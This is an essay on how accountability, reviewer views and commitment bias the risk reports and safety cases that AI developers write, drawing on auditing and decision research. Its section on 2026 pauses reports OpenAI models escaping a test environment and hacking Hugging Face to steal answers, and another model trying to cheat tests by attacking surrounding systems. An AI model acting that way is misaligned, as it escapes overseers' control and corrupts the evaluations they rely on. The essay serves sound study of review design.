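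In a second experiment, Wilks asked whether auditors foresee the problem. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with supervisors, but did not expect them to agree more if they learned the supervisor's view earlier. A safety reviewer at an AI developer who mentions a hunch in the first week of testing may likewise think that doing so is harmless.

Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, varied the reviewer's apparent preference while auditors assessed whether a client could collect the money its customers owed. Some auditors had a trusting reviewer, who was concerned about staff spending time looking for evidence against the client's explanations. Others had a sceptical reviewer, who was concerned about staff accepting those explanations too readily. The rest had a reviewer who expressed no concern either way. Auditors with the trusting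 reviewer examined fewer pieces of evidence than the others and stuck more closely to what the client had suggested. Those who did not know the reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical.

Turner's result complicates Tetlock's condition that the author must not know the audience's views. If auditors search about as hard when they know the reviewer is a sceptic as when they don't know the reviewer's views, a company may not need to hide what its reviewers think, provided they are sceptical. However, the sceptic in this experiment had no preferred verdict and only wanted good reasons before anyone accepted a convenient explanation. A safety reviewer known for demanding evidence would have a similar effect, but one known for opposing releases would give the author a particular conclusion to write towards.

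Turner also found that auditors who had to choose an action examined fewer pieces of evidence, and spent less time on each, than auditors who only had to state a judgement. An AI developer could easily apply this finding by asking staff how dangerous a model is before asking them what to do about it. Nobody seems to have tried this with risk reports.

*Evaluation Apprehension* (Bagley, 2007) reviews other audit experiments with a similar pattern. Auditors who had seen a reviewer's estimate of the risk of obsolete stock let it influence their own and put in less effort. Auditors who answered to a more aggressive partner were more willing to accept or keep risky clients. When auditors did not know the reviewer's preference, accountability mostly improved their work. For example, it made them less likely to accept a questionable accounting treatment and better at assessing a client's financial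 health.

Advertising staff conformed in a less obvious way. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about advertisements with people from the account, research and creative departments of several agencies. They first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Account and research staff relied more on the data when they expected to justify their predictions than when they did not, while creative staff relied on it less.

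Brown's explanation is that each group followed the style of the people it normally answers to. Supervisors in account service and research tend to like numbers, while creative departments favour empathy and personal judgement. People can therefore adopt the method an audience prefers without knowing which conclusion it favours. Someone assessing an AI model may not know whether a reviewer thinks it is dangerous, but may know that the reviewer trusts expert attacks more than benchmark scores, and may weight the evidence accordingly.

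In Brown's experiment, accountability clearly helped in one way, by making staff pay close attention to the data and rely more on their own judgement when the data were a poor guide. But it also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. This is a worse result than Tetlock and Kim's, in which accountable students became more realistic about how much they knew.

### Whom internal auditors report to

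If people conform to the known views of their audience, their risk ratings should change when they report to an audience with different views. Researchers have tested this on internal auditors, employees who check their own company's controls. Some report to management and others to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. The usual argument for reporting to the committee is that it leaves auditors freer to deliver bad news.

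In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, who rated the risk of fraud lower when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management. The auditors saw more personal danger in giving the committee a high rating, perhaps because they expected managers to resent hearing about a problem from the board.

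Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship on Internal Auditors' Judgments*, found the opposite. Practising internal auditors rated control risk higher when their chief reported mainly to the head of the audit committee. Control risk is the risk that a company's own checks will miss a serious error. The difference for fraud risk was only marginally significant. The auditors also rated fraud risk higher when their department would publish an assurance about the company's controls than when it would publish nothing or only describe its activities. Publishing an assurance may encourage caution because outsiders can later hold it against whoever wrote it.

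Career prospects might account for some of the conflict. In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case about a large investment that management favoured and the audit committee did not. When the company used internal audit to train future managers, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. Yet the auditors' overall recommendations were more favourable to the investment when they reported to the committee. Hoos and colleagues had not expected this result, and it is hard to explain as conformity.

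Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, made a similar comparison with experienced internal auditors in the United States and India. Future managers and career auditors gave similar risk ratings, with no significant difference between the two groups under any reporting line.

An AI developer therefore can't count on correcting biased risk ratings by changing whom its assessors report to. If an assessor at OpenAI started reporting to a head of safety instead of a head of product, the ratings might change, but these experiments give little basis for predicting by how much or even in which direction.

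### What an author at an AI developer can know

An author can get some idea from company policies of what reviewers want, but not of what they will conclude about a particular model. Anthropic asks for criticism of methods, which makes its reviewers resemble Turner's sceptic. OpenAI promises minimal disruption, which might lead an author to expect an easier review.

Repeated contact lets an author learn more about a reviewer's views, but it may also weaken the review, because trust can replace accountability. Hall and colleagues describe a theory that politically skilled employees win the trust of the people around them and so face fewer demands to explain themselves.

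Few people can also judge whether an AI model could sabotage its own developer or help someone build a weapon, and an author has probably read what many of them think about AI risk. The author may therefore still be able to guess the reviewers' views when they come from outside the company.

The decider's interests are the easiest to guess, because at Anthropic and OpenAI the chief executive or a designate has the final say in ordinary cases. An author can assume that someone who runs a company would like its new model to be ready. That preference doesn't determine how the executive will judge the evidence, and an executive who fears a public disaster may want bad news early. But an author who is unsure which attitude will prevail may find it safer to assume that the executive wants to launch on schedule.

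At an AI developer, authors therefore know reviewers' views to varying degrees. An author will often know which way a reviewer leans but not, for example, whether that reviewer will think tests on one browser adequately represent many hardened systems. Authors are most likely to engage in pre-emptive self-criticism on specific questions like this, and to conform to the reviewer's view on the overall verdict.

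### When audiences disagree

A safety reviewer and a commercial superior may push an author's risk estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the author privately puts the chance of serious misuse at 10%. The author might report 15% to the reviewer alone and 5% to the superior alone. In a report for both, the author could still write 10% if the two influences happened to be equal. But if either reader became more influential, the figure would change without any change in the model.

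Tetlock and colleagues accepted that people may combine responses, so the theory doesn't predict a single outcome here. Someone who doesn't know an audience's views might shift towards their best guess at them while also preparing for objections, and end up with a complex view somewhere in the middle. Tetlock told Beck that the checks and balances of American government should, in principle, prompt more complex thinking.

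Bagley describes two experiments, Gramling (1999) and Bierstaker and Wright (2001), in which auditors faced both a client's preferences and a partner's. When clients pressed for lower fees, managers relied more on the work of the client's own internal auditors, and auditors changed their time budgets and the tests they planned. The partner's preference made no significant difference in either experiment. The auditors may have been adjusting to a smaller budget rather than conforming to the client's views, since a lower fee pays for less work. A launch date could have the same effect at an AI developer by leaving less time for testing, even if nobody asked for a favourable result.

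Quiet pressure like this may be the hardest to resist. In *Pressures on Audit Partner’s Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, highly experienced auditors generally resisted explicit pressure from clients to approve aggressive accounting, but were more likely to agree when the pressure was subtle. By the same logic, an engineer who would refuse an order to lower a risk estimate might lower it after weeks of hearing colleagues plan the launch.

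Having several audiences also makes people anxious. Bagley compared 136 auditors who answered to nobody, to one reviewer or to several audiences. Those with several audiences were significantly more anxious than the others, while having a single reviewer made no significant difference. Bagley expected the anxiety to harm performance on a difficult analysis of financial ratios, but found no such effect. This is mildly reassuring for AI developers whose staff have to satisfy several audiences, although a short exercise cannot reproduce months of pressure.

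The audience that controls the author's career probably has more influence on the author's judgement. Hoos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in which internal auditors were less objective if they expected to move into senior management. The auditors were even less objective when the audit committee had more power over those promotions. If an AI developer let its safety board decide promotions, staff might therefore conform to the board instead of to executives.

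### Reviewers who share the company's strategy

A company's executives and safety reviewers may disagree about a release but still agree on larger questions. Most people who take a safety job at an AI developer presumably accept that the company should be building powerful models, so an author can expect them to challenge a test but not the decision to build such models.

One criticism of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is that it may not challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. Anthropic's research has shown, for instance, that ordinary safety training can fail to remove harmful behaviour that a model has learned to hide. But the company already expected to need other methods, so the result did little to change its plans. A harder challenge would be evidence that researchers cannot rely on studying a model's inner workings, or that AI systems make subtle mistakes when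 they do safety research.

Tetlock and Mellers see a similar danger in intelligence agencies, where peer reviewers may miss errors because they are too alike in outlook or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. Internal auditors also seem reluctant to criticise company leaders. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), Gramling and Schneider found that auditors were less likely to classify a problem as a material weakness, the most serious grade, if it concerned the example set by the company's leaders than if it concerned a specific process. Another possible explanation is that a bad example is harder to document than a broken process.

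Reviewers who agree with a company's strategy can still raise objections the author didn't expect. A computer security specialist may support releasing models in general but point out that the testers gave up on an attack too soon. Much of a risk report consists of technical claims that such a reviewer could dispute, so the author has to prepare for that.

Outsiders may be freer to question the strategy but know less about the model, and Tetlock's prediction requires an audience that the author believes is well informed. Bagley cites an experiment by Seta and colleagues (1989) in which undergraduates were less anxious about being assessed by two lecturers and two high school students than by two lecturers alone. If professionals react the same way, adding poorly informed outsiders to a review panel could make the author less anxious about the review. Independent reviewers can also end up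 with no audience but their own profession. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence analysts who felt accountable only to each other might start writing for one another, as academics do.

Another proposal is for reviewers to write their own case that a model is dangerous, which the author would then have to answer. At present the author chooses the framework, and reviewers who criticise a draft line by line may overlook a danger the draft leaves out. But the reviewers' case would show the author exactly what they think, so the reviewers should hold it back until the author has assessed the evidence.

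### Keeping authors from guessing the answer

A company could rotate its reviewers or keep their names secret until the author submits the report. Suppose it picks one of eight people at random. If four lean towards release and four towards delay, the author has an even chance of guessing which way the reviewer leans. If seven lean towards delay, an author who guesses delay will be right seven times out of eight, so secrecy achieves very little. Having reviewers with a mix of views therefore matters more than keeping their names secret.

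Tetlock's and Turner's experiments tested how people respond when they don't know the reviewer's views, but none tested rotating reviewers or keeping their names secret. Authors who can't guess which answer the reviewer wants might give a noncommittal one. Tetlock and colleagues considered this possibility in 1989, but people facing a listener with unknown views gave nearly the same average rating as people who answered to nobody. A more practical problem is that a new reviewer needs time to understand the model, and an author may not respect a reviewer who doesn't understand it.

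Another remedy is to have authors write down their judgements before any discussion. Wilks's experiment tested one part of this directly, and found that auditors who evaluated the evidence before hearing the partner's opinion were less influenced by it. But in the 1989 experiment, people who had stated a position and expected to defend it thought more simply afterwards. A sensible compromise would be for authors to write private notes on each piece of evidence, including what would change their minds, and leave the verdict until later. No experiment seems to have tested that combination.

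How those notes reach the decider may also matter. Kent, Arnold and Schmee found that the format in which audit staff and partners communicate, and how hard partners seek consensus with staff, can influence partners' final decisions about risk. A chief executive who receives separate written judgements can see where the experts disagreed, and may decide differently from one who hears a single agreed view.

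The most ambitious remedy is Alexander George's multiple advocacy. At an AI developer, one team would argue for release and another for delay, in front of leaders who had not revealed their own views. Tetlock recommended the idea only for study, which is not evidence that it works. The advocates would have a side to defend, and Tetlock's theory predicts that they would bolster it. Any self-critical thinking would have to come from the leaders or from staff who had not yet taken a side.

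Leaders would also find it hard to keep their views to themselves. A chief executive who has promised investors a model by spring has already shown a preference, and staying silent at the meeting will not hide it. Leaders who have made no such promise could still speak last with almost no effort. But Wilks's auditors did not realise that hearing a superior's view early makes subordinates agree with it more, so leaders may see no reason to wait unless company procedure requires it.

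## Reviews that come after the decision

People in the 1989 experiment thought more simply once they had a position to defend. Tetlock's explanation is that commitment changes the purpose of thinking. Someone who finds a flaw before taking a position can take a different one, but afterwards the flaw is evidence that they were wrong. If they can't withdraw the position, looking for more flaws only makes it harder to defend, so it makes more sense to collect reasons that support it.

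Releasing a model is a much firmer commitment than rating a policy on a questionnaire. A company can take a model offline, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. Reviewers who read a risk report after the release may still find mistakes in it, but an author who expects their questions only at that stage is less likely to look for those mistakes first.

### Staying with a failing project

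Much of the research on commitment concerns escalation, the tendency to put more into a course of action after it has started to go badly. Chatman and Flynn (2005), in *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research*, trace the idea to the psychologist Barry Staw, who had watched American presidents send more troops to Vietnam as the war got worse and his father pour his earnings into a failing chain of discount stores. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, gave people a hypothetical investment decision and then told some of them that it had turned out badly. Those who had made the original decision themselves were especially likely to invest more.

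A sceptical audience can strengthen this tendency. In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Fox and Staw ran a simulation in which participants played an administrator whose policy was failing. Participants stuck to the policy more if their job was insecure and if they had pushed it through against the board's resistance. Someone in that position has to prove to others, as well as to themselves, that the first decision was right. By the same logic, an AI developer's research lead who won approval for a training run over a safety team's objections has more to lose from a bad test result than one whom nobody opposed.

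Chatman and Flynn describe two cases from outside the laboratory. In a study of professional basketball, the amount a team had spent on a player influenced how long he spent on court and how long the team kept him, even after controlling for his performance. The Shoreham nuclear power plant cost over $5 billion, and its backers abandoned it before it began operating. Neither case is conclusive, because an expensive player may contribute things that the statistics miss, and nobody knows what less committed managers would have done at Shoreham.

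The laboratory effect has not held up well either. In 2021, Białek and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. Another team got mixed results in 2022, and the preregistered replication from 2025 only partly supported the original. Escalation probably happens, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that everyone responsible for a troubled project will defend it.

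Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment, *Deescalation strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop escalating their commitment, including setting a minimum target in advance, making failure less threatening, and two forms of accountability. People escalated less when they expected to explain how they had made their decisions, but not when they expected to answer for the results. Simonson and Staw suggested that expecting to explain their decisions had made people more vigilant, but did not measure this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the results, so the experiment is a weak basis for designing a review.

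*Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, did measure what people paid attention to. Seventy-six students each played a manager mentoring a trainee on a 22-month programme. At each of eight stages, the student could read messages about the trainee, most of them negative, and then had to keep, dismiss or transfer him. One group heard that a committee had picked the trainee. The other two groups heard that they had picked him themselves. One of these two also expected an expert panel to question them about how they made their decisions.

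Among the students who had supposedly picked the trainee, the odds of seeking out flattering messages rather than a balanced selection were about a quarter as high for those facing the panel as for the others. But the difference appeared mainly in the early stages. Moser and colleagues explain this by arguing that gathering evidence takes time and that every further month with the trainee is another decision to justify. A simpler explanation is that many of the students who took the complaints seriously had presumably got rid of the trainee by the late stages, so the ones who remained were not a fair sample. The evidence that the panel made students give up on the trainee sooner is weaker, because it rests mainly on the three groups falling in the predicted order.

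If Moser and colleagues are right, waiting for more evidence has a drawback for AI developers too. A team that keeps training a model while it investigates a worrying result learns more about the model but also becomes more invested in it.

One remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. Similarly, Chatman and Flynn report that banks became less committed to problem loans after senior managers left. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive usually has the final say on a release, and has presumably also approved the spending on the model. Separating these decisions would mean giving the release decision to a board or another executive.

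### Commitment before anyone decides

An author can also become committed before making a decision. Russo, Meloy and Wilks studied how people treat new information while choosing between two options. According to *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, people distort the information to favour whichever option is ahead at the time.

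The participants were 90 auditors from KPMG Peat Marwick and 76 salespeople from a large pharmaceutical company. Each chose between two restaurants for a business dinner, between two dry cleaners, and between two options from their own profession. For the professional decision, auditors chose which of two client companies to put first, and salespeople chose which of two doctors to visit on a short trip. Both groups distorted the information substantially, almost as much in professional decisions as in the others.

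The auditors distorted the information less than the salespeople did. Holding people accountable in a way that resembled a supervisor's review somewhat reduced distortion among the salespeople, but not at all among the auditors. The researchers thought auditors behaved as if somebody were always holding them accountable. If so, one more review may also do little to reduce distortion among an AI developer's staff. A habit of accountability does not eliminate distortion either, because the auditors still distorted the information.

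Small distortions can add up to a large error. Suppose an author starts out 60% confident that a model is below a threshold, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Ten test results then come in, each of them equally likely whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, so the author's confidence should stay at 60%. But if the author treats each result as 1.2 times as likely for a model below the threshold, the odds become

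1.5 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 to 1,

or about 90% confidence. No single reading was far wrong, and a reviewer who checked the results one by one might not object to any of them.

The author wouldn't notice the distortion either. Russo and colleagues found that people seem unaware of it while it is happening and end up fully convinced of their choice. They warn that supervisors may also miss it if they lack the subordinate's detailed knowledge, and a reviewer at an AI developer will often know less about a model than the people who tested it. The developer could have a different person interpret each test without knowing the other results. That would at least stop an early favourite from influencing every later reading.

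### From the training run to the approval

The table lists the steps of a simplified release and suggests who is likely to be committed at each one. The steps often overlap, and the entries are inferences from the research, not measurements.

| Step | What is already hard to take back | Who is likely to be committed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Money and computing time | Executives who approved the run and researchers who asked for it |
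| Launch date | Promises to customers, partners or investors | Executives and product staff |
| Evaluations | First impressions, especially those shared with colleagues | Testers and the author |
| Draft judgement | A written verdict | The author |
| Review | Replies to criticism | The author, and reviewers who have stated a view |
| Approval | The release, once it happens | Everyone who supported it |

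By the time the formal review starts, most people involved already have a position to defend. Pre-emptive self-criticism is most likely before the evaluations, when an author knows that a review is coming but has no results to interpret. A company that wants to encourage it should therefore tell the author about the review, and the kind of questions to expect, before testing begins.

OpenAI set the launch date for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before it had the test results. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a verdict to meet the date, and longer testing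 might have led to the same conclusion. But a tester who found something worrying that week would have had to ask the company to give up a plan it had already announced to its staff.

Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 after the model's launch in February 2026, having promised to publish it "shortly after the launch". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic had also deployed the model internally before releasing it to the public, and was using it heavily for coding and generating data. The report's first sentence introduces an argument that the model does not pose a significant risk. By the time the public could read that argument, a different conclusion would have meant that Anthropic had been wrong both to deploy the model internally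 and to release it.

However, the order of publication doesn't show when Anthropic's staff formed their judgement. They tested the model's alignment before releasing it, and had already committed to writing such a report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. They therefore knew beforehand that they would have to justify the judgement. Outsiders can't tell how firm their conclusion was before the launch.

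The text contains a good deal of self-criticism. The authors argue that Opus 4.6 is probably safe partly because its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had been widely used without any sign of persistent dangerous goals, but they add that this argument could not show that all future models will be safe. They call their case against misbehaviour confined to particular situations "somewhat weaker", and they do not rule out tampering with the training data. Purely defensive authors would probably have left some of this out.

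One footnote is closer to defensive bolstering. The researchers believed that Anthropic's training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but they had no precise definition of "narrow". They gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to rate each task environment from 0 (no concern) to 100. The rating failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. This is some evidence for the claim, but the researchers describe it as a way to quantify what they already believed. A harder test would have been to plant some tasks that do encourage power-seeking and see whether the model gave them high scores.

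### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

Companies sometimes change their plans after committing money to them. OpenAI halted several kinds of work in the summer of 2026, for different reasons.

The first halt came after OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

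The second halt followed tests. On 7 August, OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This is the clearest case of an internal judgement changing a plan, but the judgement was provisional. OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so its staff could still conclude later that it had or had not.

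The cause of the best-known halt is harder to establish. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release, and gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said that the incident had underscored the urgency. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

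The incident probably did more than any review to change how OpenAI worked. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It then extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also based a test on the incident, which pre-emptive self-criticism would have required someone to think of before July. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

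The Astra results are better evidence that an internal assessment can change a plan, but weak evidence for Tetlock's prediction. Staff may have tested Astra more thoroughly because they expected to justify their conclusion, or the model may have done so well that any competent tester would have warned about it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the reviewers' recommendations.

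The pauses were also easier to accept than a cancellation would have been. OpenAI says they caused great cost and delay to its research, but it released Astra on 3 September, within a month of the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. People can agree to a delay without admitting that the project was a mistake, so a delay does not severely test their commitment.

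A company can also become committed to its account of what happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and promised to publish a technical report. OpenAI later wrote that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. This may well be true and is useful to know, but it is also what a company would look for if it wanted to show that its earlier releases had been safe. Anthropic took a public position in August, when it told Axios that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Any of its staff who later found otherwise would have had to contradict their employer.

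### Does writing a safety case commit its author?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for reasons that apply even when the review comes early. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

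One of her examples is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with about thirty years of service was safe anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument when it cited experience with Opus 4.5, but also explained where the argument would stop working.

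If Leveson is right, people assigned to write a safety case become committed when they receive the assignment, before they write a word or see a result. The research on early notice would then offer little reassurance, because no one would start a safety case uncommitted. Russo and colleagues' results make this plausible. An assignment to argue that a model is safe makes safety the favoured conclusion from the start, and the writer may then interpret each new test result as supporting it.

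Research on self-justification suggests a limit to this argument. Chatman and Flynn describe a study of students who joined an officer training programme during the Vietnam War to avoid the draft. Some later learned that they would not have been drafted. They became more motivated to pursue a military career than the students whom the programme had saved from the draft, apparently because they needed another reason for having joined. An author whose manager assigned the safety case already has a reason for writing it, and so has less need to believe it. Such an author might write a one-sided document and still answer frankly when a colleague asked about its weaknesses. An author who volunteered might be more sincere and harder to persuade.

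In response to Leveson's argument, a company could instead ask authors to build the case that a model is dangerous. They would look for ways it could cause harm and explain what evidence would rule each one out. But this task also creates a commitment. Authors who have spent weeks on a frightening scenario may resist evidence that it can't happen, and authors who privately think the model is safe may write a weak case that is easy to dismiss.

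Assigning the two cases to different people would avoid the second problem, but someone committed to neither case would have to judge between them. If one author has to write both, the order probably matters. An author who starts with the case for danger would be leaning towards danger when interpreting the first results, so any distortion would tend to produce false alarms. A company that would rather delay a safe model than release a dangerous one should prefer that order.

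## Errors that accountability reduces, leaves alone or makes worse

Tetlock's theory predicts that an author will think more self-critically if they learn about the review before testing begins, have no launch to defend and can't guess what the reviewer thinks. But this helps only with errors that self-criticism can correct.

According to Lerner and Tetlock's 2003 survey, the effect of accountability on an error depends largely on what causes it. Accountability reduces errors that people make through lack of attention or self-criticism, and could avoid by looking harder at the information they already have. It has no effect when people lack a method, such as a rule of probability, that they couldn't discover through effort alone. It makes errors worse when the wrong answer is easier to defend than the right one, or when people use information that they should ignore but have no obvious reason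 to ignore.

### Lack of effort and lack of knowledge

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, made a similar distinction for auditors. Effort-related biases, which she also called strategic, arise when people settle for a rough answer because a better one would take more work. Having to justify the answer makes the extra work worthwhile. Data-related biases arise from what people know or remember and how they use it. Kennedy expected accountability not to help with these, because it gives people no new knowledge.

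She tested one bias of each kind. Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last, and accountability removed it among MBA students. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when estimating what someone without that knowledge would think. Accountability did not reduce it among MBA students or professional auditors.

The curse of knowledge could easily affect a risk report. A biologist judging how much a model's answers would help a novice can't forget years of training and may think an answer too elementary to matter. The same bias could also affect Anthropic's reviews of its past decisions to use models internally, because an author who knows that nothing went wrong will struggle to judge those decisions as if the outcome were unknown. If Kennedy is right, a demanding reviewer won't solve either problem. Testing the model with real novices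 would help with the biologist's problem, because the biologist would no longer have to guess.

The auditors in Kennedy's research showed no recency bias to begin with. She suggested that they had brought the habit of accountability from work, but professional habits don't always prevent this bias. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found it in staff auditors who judged whether a company could stay in business. A simple technique for reviewing their own work removed the bias, which suggests that people may be able to correct some effort-related errors without a second person.

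*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes a newer set of experiments, modelled on Tetlock's murder case. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, about a chief executive suspected of mismanaging a bankrupt organisation. Students and professional regulators both judged the executive more harshly if the incriminating half came last. Telling some participants that somebody would assess their judgements made no difference, apparently because people missed or disregarded the instruction. An author at an AI developer could overlook a sentence about reviews in a policy document just as easily.

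The researchers then tried a stronger version on 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. Those who expected this remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it, but were no better at connecting the arguments on each side. In a risk report, the same effect would mean fewer misreported test results but not necessarily a sounder verdict.

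An author may wrongly rule out a dangerous ability because they never asked whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw it out. Accountability could help here, because it made the students in Tetlock and Kim's experiment more realistic about their predictions. But the author may also be wrong because nobody at the company knows which prompt or tool would draw the ability out, and thinking harder about the failed tests won't reveal that prompt or tool. A reviewer can't easily tell these cases apart, since both end in a confident statement that the model can't do something.

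Accountability may help even less with dangers that the company's policy doesn't list. An author who imagines a critic's questions will probably think first of the categories in the policy, because the reviewers know them too. The author could then assess the listed dangers better but pay less attention to others. To counteract this, reviewers could ask every author to describe one serious danger outside the listed categories, though they couldn't expect this to reveal dangers that nobody has thought of.

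### Weak evidence in a long report

The clearest case of accountability making judgement worse is a 1989 experiment on the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant details to weaken the influence of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for more than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80% of students had rated each of these details as worthless for predicting grades.

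The participants also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. The relevant facts included violent fantasies and a drinking problem, and the irrelevant ones included a skiing injury. Tetlock and Boettger told all participants to predict a grade average of about 3.0, or choose the middle of an 11-point scale for child abuse, if they had no useful information. The table shows how far the average prediction was from that neutral answer.

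| Prediction | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Share of the distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Irrelevant details moved everyone towards the neutral answer, but they moved accountable students about twice as far. Each average comes from only 20 students, and the same students made both kinds of prediction, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

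Accountable students seem to have made more use of all the information they received, whether or not it was relevant. General caution doesn't explain the result, because their predictions were as bold as everyone else's when they had only relevant facts, and bolder when they received extra relevant facts that pointed the same way. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Among students who had irrelevant details, those with more complex thoughts made predictions closer to the average.

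The instructions led accountable students to expect an interview about the types of information people use to form impressions, so they may have felt that they ought to use everything. A reviewer who goes through a list of test results and asks whether the author considered each one could make the author feel the same obligation.

To see how dilution could affect a risk report, suppose its author thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. An expert test then produces a warning that is nine times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the author should multiply the odds by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1, which raises the probability to 90%.

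The report also contains four reassuring results, such as the model refusing some crude requests and doing badly on an outdated quiz. Suppose each result was equally likely whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Each one then multiplies the odds by 1, so the correct answer is still 90%.

An author who averages the evidence gets a very different answer. If each reassuring result seems to suggest a 30% chance, the average is

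(90 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 42%.

An author who averages gets (90 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 58%, even if they realise that each of the four results alone would leave the chance at 50%.

Real test results are usually at least slightly informative, but averaging is still a mistake. If each of the four reassuring results were 0.9 times as likely for a model over the threshold as for one under it, the odds that the model is over it would be 9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 5.9 to 1, or about 86%. It would take about 21 independent results like these to bring the chance back to 50%.

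Dilution can also exaggerate danger, if an author surrounds one conclusive reassuring result with vague worries. In either case, adding material can make a report worse. Reviewers who want more evidence could ask the author to state how many times as likely each result would be if the model had crossed the threshold than if it had not. Results with a ratio close to one could then go in an appendix.

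### Answers that are easy to defend

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether they would allow a drug on the American market. People who felt accountable were especially unwilling to accept risk from a drug that was not yet on sale. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, they were also more likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, although the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They did this even though they also thought about the problem in more complex ways.

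Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion combined with fear of blame. People harmed by a new drug can say who harmed them, while those it would have saved may never find out that it could have helped. Releasing an AI model is similar, so accountable staff might lean towards delay.

But the status quo depends on what the company is already doing. If it has announced a launch date, cancelling is the change, and the customers and colleagues who lose out can complain. The same fear of blame might then favour release. We therefore can't predict from the experiment whether accountability would make an AI developer too cautious or too bold.

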